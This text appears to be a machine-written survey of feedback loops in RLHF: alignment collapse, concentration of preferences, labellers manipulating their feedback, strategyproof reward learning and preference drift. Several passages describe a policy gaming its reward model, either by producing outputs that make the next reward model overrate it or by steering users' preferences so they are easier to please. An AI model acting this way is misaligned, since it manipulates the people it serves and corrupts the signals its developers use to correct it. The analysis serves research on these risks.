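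The gold model is an imperfect reward model. The experiment shows that small proxies can learn to agree with one large model in a few rounds, which may be easier than agreeing with many people who disagree with each other.

### Does the contraction theorem apply?

Wolf and colleagues argue that the theorem guaranteeing convergence under weak feedback does not apply to their loop. Small changes in a reward model can greatly change the best policy, so they conclude that the distribution map is generally not ε-sensitive and that convergence at a steady rate is not guaranteed.

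Under the formula for the best policy, raising one response's score by 0.001 relative to another multiplies its odds by exp(0.001/τ). In these experiments τ was 0.0001, so the odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Without the penalty, the best policy would switch from one response to another as soon as their scores crossed, and no finite ε would exist. The penalty makes ε finite, but still far too large for the theorem to apply. A larger τ would reduce ε, but the policy would then learn less from the reward model.

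In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, before the policy reaches this optimum, so the policy reacts less sharply than the formula implies. Even so, the theorem does not apply to the proxies, because they are neural networks.

Retraining may still succeed where the theorem does not guarantee it, because the theorem's condition allows for the worst possible response. When preferences are fixed, a change in the policy only changes which comparisons are common, and by Hardt's argument this does not affect a flexible enough reward model. The proxies in the experiment moved closer to the gold model over successive rounds, even though the theorem did not guarantee that they would.

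### A policy that anticipates the next reward model

The loop described so far trains the policy as if the current reward model were permanent, much as the bank retrained its model as if its data were permanent. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a policy that accounts for how its outputs will change the next reward model. In the paper's game, the policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, which is fitted to the policy's outputs.

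They write the gradient of the policy's full objective as the sum of two terms. The first is the usual one, which raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. The second, which they call parameter steering, measures how an output would change the reward model's parameters and, through them, the scores of the policy's outputs in general. Standard training leaves out the second term. They argue that a policy trained without it exploits the reward model's errors and that the resulting data can reinforce those errors, a failure they call alignment collapse.

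Computing the second term exactly is impractical for a large model. Their approximation considers only how training on an output would change that output's own score. If r(y) is the predicted score, U(y) the true one and g(y) the gradient of r(y) with respect to the reward model's parameters, the policy maximizes

r(y) − γ(r(y) − U(y))‖g(y)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the correction. If the reward model overrates an output, people's judgements will lower its score in the next round, so the formula counts it for less now. An underrated output gets a bonus. Since developers do not know U(y), Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that estimates the error from the last two reward models. An output whose score has just fallen was probably overrated, so the policy should avoid it.

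The experiment tested both versions on a language model with a billion parameters, using a separate, frozen model in place of human raters. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight candidate responses and was trained on the one rated best, either by the reward model alone or by the reward model with the correction. Another model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

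| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the rater's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from two reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain came from information that no developer has when choosing between outputs. The practical version won only slightly more often than it lost, and nearly half of its comparisons were ties. The reward model was also unusually rigid because the researchers trained only its final layer. In their smaller simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model could not represent the true utility, and a larger reward model substantially improved standard training even without the correction. Developers with a capable reward model may therefore gain less from the correction than these win rates suggest.

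The full parameter-steering term also carries a risk that the approximation mostly avoids. The policy still maximizes predicted reward, so it gains from any output that causes the next reward model to overrate the policy. Gauthier and colleagues observe that the term gives such outputs a bonus. Their claim that foresight improves alignment rests on a linear example and the experiments, and does not follow from the policy's objective alone.

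### How a 70% preference becomes 98% of outputs

Some methods do without a separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study one called identity preference optimization, for which they can write each round's result exactly. For a given prompt, let P(i, j) be the probability that people prefer response i to response j. Let μ(j) be the probability that j appears in a comparison. The average chance that i wins is then

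w(i) = the sum over j of P(i, j)μ(j),

and the new policy gives i a probability proportional to π_ref(i)·exp(βw(i)). The win rate takes the place of the reward, and β controls how strongly the policy responds to it.

Each round depends on the previous one through two parameters, α and λ. The reference policy is a blend that gives weight α to the latest policy and 1 − α to a fixed policy. A share λ of the responses used in comparisons comes from the latest policy, and the rest come from a fixed source.

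Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and people prefer A 70% of the time. A response ties with itself, so A's win rate is 0.5μ(A) + 0.7μ(B) and B's is 0.3μ(A) + 0.5μ(B). The difference is 0.2 for any μ. With β = 2, each round therefore adds 0.4 to the log-odds of A in the reference policy.

If the reference is always the uniform policy (α = 0), A's log-odds are 0.4 after every round and the policy writes A 59.9% of the time. If the developers replace the reference with the latest policy each round (α = 1), the additions accumulate. Starting from even odds, A's log-odds reach 4 after ten rounds, and the policy writes A 98.2% of the time. With a blend, the log-odds approach 0.4/(1 − α):

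| Weight α on the latest policy | Share of A after ten rounds | Share of A in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 0.9 | 93.1% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 100% |

Whether 98% is a good outcome depends on what the 70% represents. If A is better and raters make mistakes 30% of the time, the policy should write A. If 30% of people want B, the policy no longer gives them what they want. The comparisons are the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the policy's outputs might also conclude that people had come to prefer A more strongly, even though their preferences had not changed.

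Chen and colleagues prove that this concentration occurs more generally. They assume that people's preferences rank responses in a consistent order, and that a response wins at least as often against a lower-ranked response as against a higher-ranked one. Both assumptions hold under Bradley–Terry. If α = 1, the policy eventually produces only the top response. If α is below 1, some variety remains, but the top response's share can approach 100% as β or α increases.

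They argue that choosing a more varied fixed reference cannot fundamentally prevent this. But in the two-response example with α = 0.9, a fixed reference that favours B by one unit of log-odds does reduce the long-run share of A from 98.2% to 95.3%.

With more than two responses, the choice of comparisons matters too. Suppose a third, poor response C loses to B 99% of the time and to A 99.6% of the time. If people compare A and B almost only with C, the win rates of A and B differ by less than 0.01. If the opponents are instead drawn equally from A and B, and never include C, the difference is 0.2. As the policy stops writing poor responses, comparisons of its own outputs produce larger differences in win rate between the good ones, which makes the next policy more concentrated.

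*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a related loop, in which developers use a reward function to select some of a generative model's outputs and then retrain the model on them. With one fixed reward function, the model tends to collapse onto a narrow set of outputs. Using several reward functions can prevent this under certain conditions. If the 30% who want B are a distinct group, giving them their own reward function would be one way to keep B.

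### Preferences that go round in a circle

People's choices may also have no consistent order. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can represent these preferences, so the scores a reward model learns depend on which responses people compare. If the policy mostly writes A, then C has the highest win rate and retraining moves the policy towards C. After that B has the highest win rate, then A, and the cycle repeats.

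Chen and colleagues show when these movements fail to die down. If people prefer each response to the next with probability ½ + a, and the fixed policies are uniform, writing each response a third of the time is a fixed point. It is unstable if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

A policy that starts near this point but not on it then keeps oscillating. When a = 0.2 and all comparisons come from the latest policy, this happens for β above 8.7 if the reference is fixed and for β above 3.8 if α = 0.9. If α = 1, it happens for any β above zero.

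They also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy for any preferences, cyclic or not:

α + (βλ/2)‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where P − ½ is the table of preference probabilities with ½ subtracted from each, and the bars denote the largest factor by which this table can stretch a vector. Like the condition for retraining the bank's model, it ensures that every round brings any two policies closer together. It is cautious. In the three-response cycle with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, it guarantees convergence for β up to 2.9, while the fixed point does not become unstable until β reaches 7.5. Developers can satisfy it by anchoring more to a fixed reference, responding less strongly to each round's comparisons, or drawing more of the compared responses from a fixed source.

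To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from a data set in which people had rated responses on several qualities. Each table covered four responses to a prompt. They calculated each pair's preference probability from the difference between the two responses' ratings on one randomly chosen quality. After filtering, 4,924 tables had a consistent order and 118 had cycles. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, raising either α or the product βλ increased the average size of oscillations in the cyclic tables and made policies more concentrated in the ordered ones. A parallel analysis of direct preference optimization, a more widely used method of the same type, gave similar results.

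The simulations applied the update formula to tables and did not train a language model. The cycles also arose partly from how the researchers built the tables, because comparing A with B on one quality and B with C on another can easily produce a cycle. Real raters may weigh several qualities at once, so these experiments do not show how often cycles would occur in practice.

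## People who choose their feedback to influence the learner

The retraining experiments replaced human raters with a gold reward model, whose labels did not depend on what the policy would learn from them. People may care what a system learns. Someone who knows that it learns from their choices can make those choices to influence its next version, even if their preferences stay the same.

Choosing feedback to influence the learner resembles strategic classification, except that people alter the label instead of the features. A loan applicant changes their features x to get approved by a classifier that the bank has already published. A labeller changes the reported preference, which is the outcome the reward model learns to predict, and benefits if the next policy suits them better. The labeller therefore moves first and the learner responds, as when spammers anticipate a filter that retrains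 every few hours. Altering a label can also take very little effort, because the labeller only has to tick the other box and faces no penalty unless somebody checks.

### Listeners who manage their recommendations

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) models a user who receives a series of recommendations. A naive user responds to each one in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time. A strategic user chooses responses to maximize total enjoyment over the whole series, based on how they expect the algorithm to react.

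Suppose playing a certain song is worth 1 to a listener, who believes that if they play it, the app will recommend only similar songs, worth 0.5 each. If they skip it, later songs will be more varied and worth 0.7 each. With ten songs still to come, playing it gives 1 + 5 = 6 and skipping it gives 7, so a strategic listener skips a song they like. With only three to come, playing it gives 2.5 and skipping it gives 2.1, so the same listener plays it. A listener who believes that the app learns only from "likes" can play the song without pressing "like" and get 1 + 7 = 8. A naive listener plays the song in every case.

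Cen and colleagues tested whether people's behaviour depends on these two beliefs. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Half were told to expect personalized recommendations at the end, and the other half were told that the study was about what the general population likes. Everyone used the player for a five-minute warm-up and then for a second five-minute session. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told nothing about how it worked. The player in fact chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations.

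Participants who read about likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read about listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. Cen and colleagues argue that this shows participants were not mainly doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

The model also implies that describing the algorithm should matter more to people who expect recommendations from it, but the study found no significant interaction of this kind. Habit may be the reason, since, as Cen and colleagues note, people who manage their recommendations on real platforms may do the same in an experiment that promises none. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they managed their recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it, and others used private browsing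 or kept separate accounts for different moods.

### Giving up money to train an AI

The clearest evidence that people will give up money to influence a learner comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6. In the first experiment, 110 participants were told that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 were told nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did, whether the offers came from the AI or from people.

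Participants training the AI might have rejected low offers to get better offers for themselves later. A second experiment therefore added a group whose responses would train an AI that only other people would encounter. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, and the researchers detected no difference between it and the group training an AI for themselves.

The stakes were tiny. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, or about 0.6 cents on average. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, so feeling watched may explain some of the effect.

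*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a press release from the researchers' university, WashU. Participants later played again, knowing that their responses would no longer train anything, and those who had trained an AI continued to behave differently. A developer therefore may not recover people's ordinary behaviour by telling them that training has ended.

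Self-interest does not explain these choices well. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. Accepting low offers would have earned participants money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them in future. They rejected unfair offers anyway, the opposite of what a best-response model that counted only money would predict.

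It is less clear which behaviour a developer should learn from. People reject low offers more often when an AI is learning from them than when nobody is, so these rejections are poor data for predicting ordinary play. But if the goal is an AI that makes offers people consider fair, choices made with that goal in mind may be more relevant.

### How one labeller can outvote the rest

When labellers disagree about what the policy should do, each has a reason to exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies k labellers who each compare n pairs of responses. A labeller's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights differ between labellers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller who chooses more consistently appears to have stronger preferences, so a labeller can exaggerate a weight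 by choosing as if it were larger. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Two existing methods fail this test. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes a cautious estimate of the labellers' total score. Suppose response A has features (½, ½) and response B has (¾, 0). The first labeller has weights (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). A has a total score of 1 and B has ¾, so the method chooses A. If the first labeller pretends to have weights (1, −1), A's total falls to ½ and the method chooses B. The first labeller now gets ¾ instead of ½, and the second gets nothing. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the score of the worst-off labeller, fails in a similar example.

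One labeller's false feedback can destroy almost all the value that the group would otherwise get. Suppose ten labellers would each get about 0.1 from response A, and an eleventh would get 0 from A and 0.01 from B. B also has plenty of a third feature, such as bullet points, that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller pretends to care about bullet points as much as the method allows, B's reported total can slightly exceed A's. The method then chooses B, and the true total falls from about 1 to 0.01. This is possible because the ten have weak preferences and one labeller may report a preference as strong as all of theirs combined. A tighter limit on reported strength would reduce the damage, but it would also give too little weight to labellers whose strong preferences are real.

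### The price of honest reports

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method can do badly. For methods that don't randomize, the argument runs as follows:

1. Give each response its own feature, so that a labeller can value each one separately. Let every labeller's favourite be worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and the rest almost nothing.
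2. A strategyproof method for choosing a response is then also a strategyproof voting rule.
3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that can elect three or more candidates must be a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite.
4. Suppose everyone except the dictator has the same favourite, which is the dictator's second choice, and nobody else values the dictator's favourite. The rule picks a response with a total value of about 1, when another was worth almost k.

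A rule that can elect only two candidates does no better, since both may be nearly worthless to everyone. Randomizing does not help either. So in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves only 1/k of the possible total, or a tenth with ten, however much data it has.

The theorem allows for every possible set of preferences and responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently, which lets them use medians.

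Suppose three labellers disagree about how many warnings answers should include. The policy can set the level of warnings, z, anywhere from −1 (none) to 1 (many), and a labeller with weight θ gets a payoff of θz. The true weights are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.4. The policy sets z to 1 if the combined weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative.

| Third labeller reports | Mean weight | Policy using the mean | Median weight | Policy using the median |
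|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (the truth) | 0.03 | Many warnings | 0.2 | Many warnings |
| −1 | −0.17 | No warnings | 0.2 | Many warnings |

With the mean, the third labeller can exaggerate to turn a loss of 0.4 into a gain of 0.4, but the total for all three then falls from 0.1 to −0.1. With the median, the third labeller cannot change the outcome, because every negative report leaves the median at 0.2.

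The median achieves this by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when they are telling the truth. If the third labeller's true weight were −0.9, no warnings would give a total of 0.4 and many warnings would give −0.4, but the median would still select many warnings.

When features come in fixed bundles, labellers again have an incentive to lie. Suppose three labellers with weights (1, 0.3), (0.4, 1) and (0.5, 0) judge responses A and B from the earlier example. The median weights are 0.5 and 0.3, which give A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.375. The first labeller prefers B and can make it win by reporting a second weight of 0 instead of 0.3, which lowers the second median to 0.

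The proposed mechanism, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeller's weights separately by maximum likelihood and puts a confidence region around each estimate. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across all sets of median weights consistent with those regions. A labeller can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by misreporting, where d is the number of features and κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The gain may not be zero, because estimation error can give a small weight the wrong sign.

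If labellers report truthfully, the average score falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out coverage and logarithmic factors. The second term grows with the number of labellers, so doubling k requires four times as many comparisons from each labeller to keep it constant. The first term shrinks as k grows only if the median weight approaches the mean, as it does when preferences are spread symmetrically. If 60% of people have a weight of 0.1 and 40% have a weight of −1, the mean is −0.34, but the median will side with the 60% however many people the developers ask.

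### Training people to fit the preference model

Developers can also influence the labellers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula the learner assumes. Participants first learned the scoring rules for a vehicle moving on a grid, which included −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. They then compared short paths of the vehicle. Because participants had been taught the rules, the researchers knew the true reward function.

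Two models of how people choose between such paths can give opposite predictions. The partial return model assumes that people compare the points scored along each path, while the regret model assumes that they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. One path of three moves collects two coins but ends eight moves from the goal, and another collects nothing but ends two moves away. The first scores −1 and the second −3, so the partial return model predicts that 88% of people prefer the first. But the best possible play from the end of each path would give final totals of 41 and 45, so the regret model predicts that 98% prefer the second.

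The researchers tried three kinds of intervention. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, trained participants to calculate one of them, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage participants to choose by partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage them to choose by regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making". They then fitted a reward function to each group's choices and checked how often it led to near-optimal driving.

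| Intervention | Target model | Choices fit the target better than control? | Learned reward leads to better driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train on the same task | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then switch to a new task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
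| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, with random events | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

The last experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The tunnels separate regret from the change in expected return, which also counts good and bad luck. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move choices towards the model based on change in expected return. It significantly moved them towards the regret model, which shows that rewording a question can influence choices in an unintended way.

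The display experiment had about 40 participants per group, and the others had only 9 or 10. The last column is based on comparing performance curves, without a significance test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new task tired people out. The control group's choices already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

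### Better measurement or more compliant data?

A better fit can mean either that the learner now interprets people's choices correctly or that people have learned to give answers that are easy to predict. The second case is steering, in the sense used for the bank, because the loss falls as a result of a change in the population. For example, if a developer trained annotators always to prefer the longer response, a reward model that counted words would fit their choices very well, but the developer would learn nothing about what anyone values.

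In the driving task, the researchers could tell these cases apart because they had set the true rewards themselves. Most of the interventions led to better driving, which is good evidence that they improved measurement. Training people to use partial return on the same task was the exception. It clearly improved the fit, so a developer without the driving test would have counted it a success, but it led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to the difficulty of identifying the reward function from partial returns.

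Developers who train language models on human judgements have no known reward function to check against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is plausible when the rewards are points in a game, but harder to establish when people are judging an essay or medical advice, since instructions on how to judge may also affect what they come to value. A developer could at least ask people who had not received the training whether they were satisfied with what the resulting policy did. The three formulas also make the same predictions when people compare single responses, as they usually do for language models, so these interventions matter mainly for longer tasks.

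### Literal and pedagogic feedback

Some people alter their feedback to help the learner. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal human, who does what is best apart from its effect on the learner, from a pedagogic one, who chooses what will teach the learner most effectively. The paper calls a learner literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes it is learning from. The human and the learner have the same objective, unlike the labellers who exaggerate to outvote each other.

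Suppose a music app plays a jazz song and sees only whether the listener presses "like". There are three equally common kinds of listener, who value the app's next playlist as follows:

| Listener | Only jazz | Some jazz | No jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Casual listener | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Slightly prefers other music | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Literal listeners press "like" if they enjoy the song, so fans and casual listeners do. The best the app can then do is to play only jazz after a "like" and no jazz otherwise. A casual listener who understands this will withhold the "like", because no jazz is worth 5 to them and only jazz is worth 2. If the app in turn expects listeners to do this, its best choice after no "like" is some jazz. The average values are:

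| | Literal app | Pedagogic app |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listeners | 7.33 | 7.00 |
| Pedagogic listeners | 8.33 | 8.67 |

The result is best when people teach and the learner correctly interprets their feedback as teaching, and worst when the learner interprets literal feedback as teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, apart from ties, whenever human and learner share the same goal. The pedagogic learner is the best response to pedagogic humans, so it does at least as well with them as the literal learner does. Pedagogic humans are the best response to the literal learner, so they do at least as well with it as literal humans do. The literal learner is the best response to literal humans, so it does at least as well with them as the pedagogic learner does.

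Literal interpretation is therefore safer for a designer who does not know which kind of human to expect. A literal learner does at least as well with humans who teach as with humans who are literal. Literal interpretation also did better in Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data. In the jazz example, however, the pedagogic app does better on average if more than half of listeners teach, provided that they teach in the way the app is designed for.

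A real data set may contain feedback from people who are trying to influence the learner and from people who are not. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants in the ultimatum game could consent to AI training and could choose whether to read about how their data would be used. Most consented, but most did not read the information. Those who consented without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because reading was optional, the readers may already have differed from the others. Whatever the reason for the difference, a learner that interpreted everyone's feedback the same way would misinterpret some people's, and a record of who consented would not show which people those were.

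## Preferences that the deployed model changes

When labellers exaggerate, a well-designed method may still recover their underlying preferences. But if exposure to a deployed system changes what people prefer, which is called preference drift, a reward model can fit their honest choices perfectly and still misjudge what they would have chosen without the system.

### A preference that confirms itself

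The following small model is an illustration and does not describe any real system. People choose between two kinds of answer, A and B. Let r* be the log-odds with which they would choose A if no system had influenced them, and let r̂ be the deployed reward model's estimate of those log-odds. Suppose the system moves people towards its own estimate, so that their actual log-odds of choosing A are r* + k·r̂, where k is the strength of the influence. With r* = 1 and k = 0.5, and with each refit setting r̂ to the log-odds just observed, retraining goes as follows:

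| Deployed estimate r̂ | Observed log-odds | People who choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 87% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |

The estimates approach r*/(1 − k) = 2, the only stable value. The stable model correctly predicts that 88% of people will choose A, but only 73% would choose it without the system's influence.

The developers cannot detect this gap with held-out comparisons, just as the bank could not detect its influence from its data once retraining had settled. A population with r* = 2 and k = 0 would produce the same data, and so would one with r* = 0 and k = 1, whose members have no preference of their own and adopt the system's. If the developers have data only from the stable deployment, the share who would choose A without any influence could be anywhere from 50% to 88%.

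As with the bank's default rates, a second deployment can separate the two causes. If the log-odds are 1 when r̂ = 0 and 1.5 when r̂ = 1, then r* = 1 and k = 0.5. But this assumes that r* and k are the same in both deployments. If r* rises by 0.5 between the two for an unrelated reason, such as a change in fashion, the observed log-odds go from 1 to 2, and the developers conclude that k = 1, twice its true value.

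Influence that outlasts the system causes the opposite error. Suppose the developers switch from the stable model to r̂ = 0 to see what people choose when left alone. If people respond to the average of the current and previous estimates, their log-odds fall only to 1.5, and the developers infer that k = 0.25 and that 82% of people prefer A. If the influence were permanent, nothing would change after the switch, and the developers would conclude that the system had never influenced anyone.

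Deploying two models at once to randomly chosen groups would remove the effect of fashion, but not the effect of what people had already seen.

### When outputs and preferences change together

In the first example, people's preferences shift in response to a single number. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a generative model and its users' preferences both change. In each round, the model produces K candidates, users select one, and developers train the next model on the selected outputs.

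Each output x has a list of features φ(x), such as its topic or style. A vector w records how much people value each feature, and the reward of x is the product w·φ(x). People select a candidate with probability proportional to exp(τ w·φ(x)), which for two candidates is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model and the preferences then change according to

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η)·p_ref(x) + η·pₜ(x)·Hₜ(x),

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)·wₜ + β·φ̄ₜ₊₁.

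In the first equation, pₜ(x) is the share of x among the model's outputs, and Hₜ(x) is above 1 if people select x more often than chance. A share η of the training data is selected outputs, and the rest is reference data, such as real photographs, whose distribution p_ref never changes. In the second equation, φ̄ₜ₊₁ is the average of the features in the new model's outputs, and β sets how fast people's preferences move towards it.

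If developers use no reference data (η = 1), any single output can be an equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and people's preferences match the output's features exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that the model comes to produce only one output if that output's share is large enough at the start and people's preferences are close enough to its features.

Drift can even cause an output that people initially like less to win. Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, with no features in common. People choose among many candidates, with τ = 1 and β = 0.5. At first they value A's features 0.1 more than B's, but the model produces A only 10% of the time.

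| Round | Share of A | How much more people value A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10.9% | −0.34 |
| 2 | 8.0% | −0.59 |
| 3 | 4.6% | −0.75 |
| 4 | 2.2% | −0.85 |

If preferences had stayed fixed, A's share would have grown every round until the model produced only A. With drift, people come to like what they mostly see, and B takes over. The result depends on how fast preferences drift compared with how strongly people's selections change the model. With β = 0.01 and τ = 5, A overtakes B in the sixth round.

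Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data there is only one equilibrium, and the model and the preferences approach it from any starting point. Their proof, like the one for the bank's retraining, shows that each round brings the paths from any two starting points closer together. It requires η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p and L_w limit how strongly the selected outputs can react to changes in the model and in preferences. For τ = 1, this condition requires at least 99.7% reference data, far more than in the example above, where an even mix of reference data and selected outputs is enough.

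A single equilibrium does not protect people's original preferences. In the example, if the reference data contain A and B equally often, people end up indifferent between the two, however much they preferred A at the start. If the data favour A, people end up preferring A. Whoever chooses the reference data therefore helps determine what people will want. Wei and colleagues treat this as a design tool and give an algorithm for finding the cheapest reference data that keep chosen kinds of output above a minimum share. They acknowledge that someone could use the same method to filter content out.

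The researchers tested the theory on an image generator with ten classes of images. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images, a simulated user selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on the selection. When the user initially preferred only airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of images to over 95%. When the user initially preferred cats, cats became dominant in the same way. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed nearly equal in both cases. A small language model trained on news articles behaved similarly but less smoothly.

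These experiments provide little evidence about preference drift. In the main runs β was 0.01, so the simulated user's preferences hardly changed in 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the share of reference data. A user who always wanted only airplanes would have produced much the same result. When they raised β to 0.3, the share of airplanes grew more slowly at first, because the user's preferences moved towards the varied images the generator was still producing.

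There were also no human participants. The rule that preferences move towards the average output and the formula for how people select are both assumptions. Real people might instead tire of what they see most often, and the model would then need a different second equation.

### Policies that change their own rewards

Performative reinforcement learning covers such cases more generally, because it does not specify how people react. Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy chooses the actions, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both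 the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. A recommender system, for example, may change what its users enjoy as well as what they do next.

The definitions of performatively stable and performatively optimal carry over, with total reward in place of loss.

One of their examples has a single state and two actions. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, action a earns ½ − εθ and action b earns ½ + εθ. For instance, a could be playing demanding music and b playing easy music, where hearing some demanding music makes easy music more enjoyable. Whenever the app plays any demanding music, easy music earns more, so retraining removes demanding music altogether. The resulting stable policy, θ = 0, earns ½ per step, while the optimal policy, θ = ¼, earns ½ + ε/8. The app would do better to keep playing some demanding music despite its lower ratings, but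 retraining cannot lead to that policy.

Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable policy exists if rewards and transitions change smoothly enough with the policy. To guarantee that retraining reaches one, they penalize policies that concentrate on a few states and actions. Their condition requires a very large penalty coefficient, about 2 million with ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.01. The penalty would then be at least 5 million even for the most evenly spread policy, while the total discounted reward could be at most 10 if each step's reward is at most 1. A policy trained this way would hardly respond to the rewards. The guarantee covers the worst case, so weaker penalties may work in practice.

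People usually adjust to a system over time. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let each round's environment depend on the previous environment and the current policy. They compare retraining after every round with delayed retraining, which keeps each policy in place for several rounds so that the environment can settle. A third method also keeps each policy for several rounds but trains on the data from all of them, and it converged significantly faster in their simulations. Their analysis assumes that the influence of earlier environments fades, so that the same policy always leads to the same environment eventually. This assumption excludes the permanent lock-in that Wei and colleagues describe.

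All of these methods look for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. Like the methods for the bank that compare losses, it deploys slightly altered policies and estimates a slope from the differences in their total rewards. It then uses this slope to find the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that give every action some minimum probability, and moves the current policy part of the way towards it.

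The minimum probability keeps the slope finite. The method also adds a bonus for varied actions. Chen and Huang prove that if this bonus is large enough compared with the environment's sensitivity, any policy that cannot be improved by following the slope is optimal. The number of trial policies grows as 1/Δ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the permitted shortfall in value, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many. Each trial policy must be deployed, which is easy in their simulation but may not be when the environment consists of people.

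Such a policy is optimal only with respect to its rewards. If those rewards are ratings from people the policy has already changed, it can get higher ratings by making them easier to please, which is another way of steering them.

### Judging a system by preferences it has changed

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) modifies the Markov decision process to make this question explicit. In its dynamic reward Markov decision process, a person has a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world. The same event may then be good under the reward function of one cognitive state and bad under that of another.

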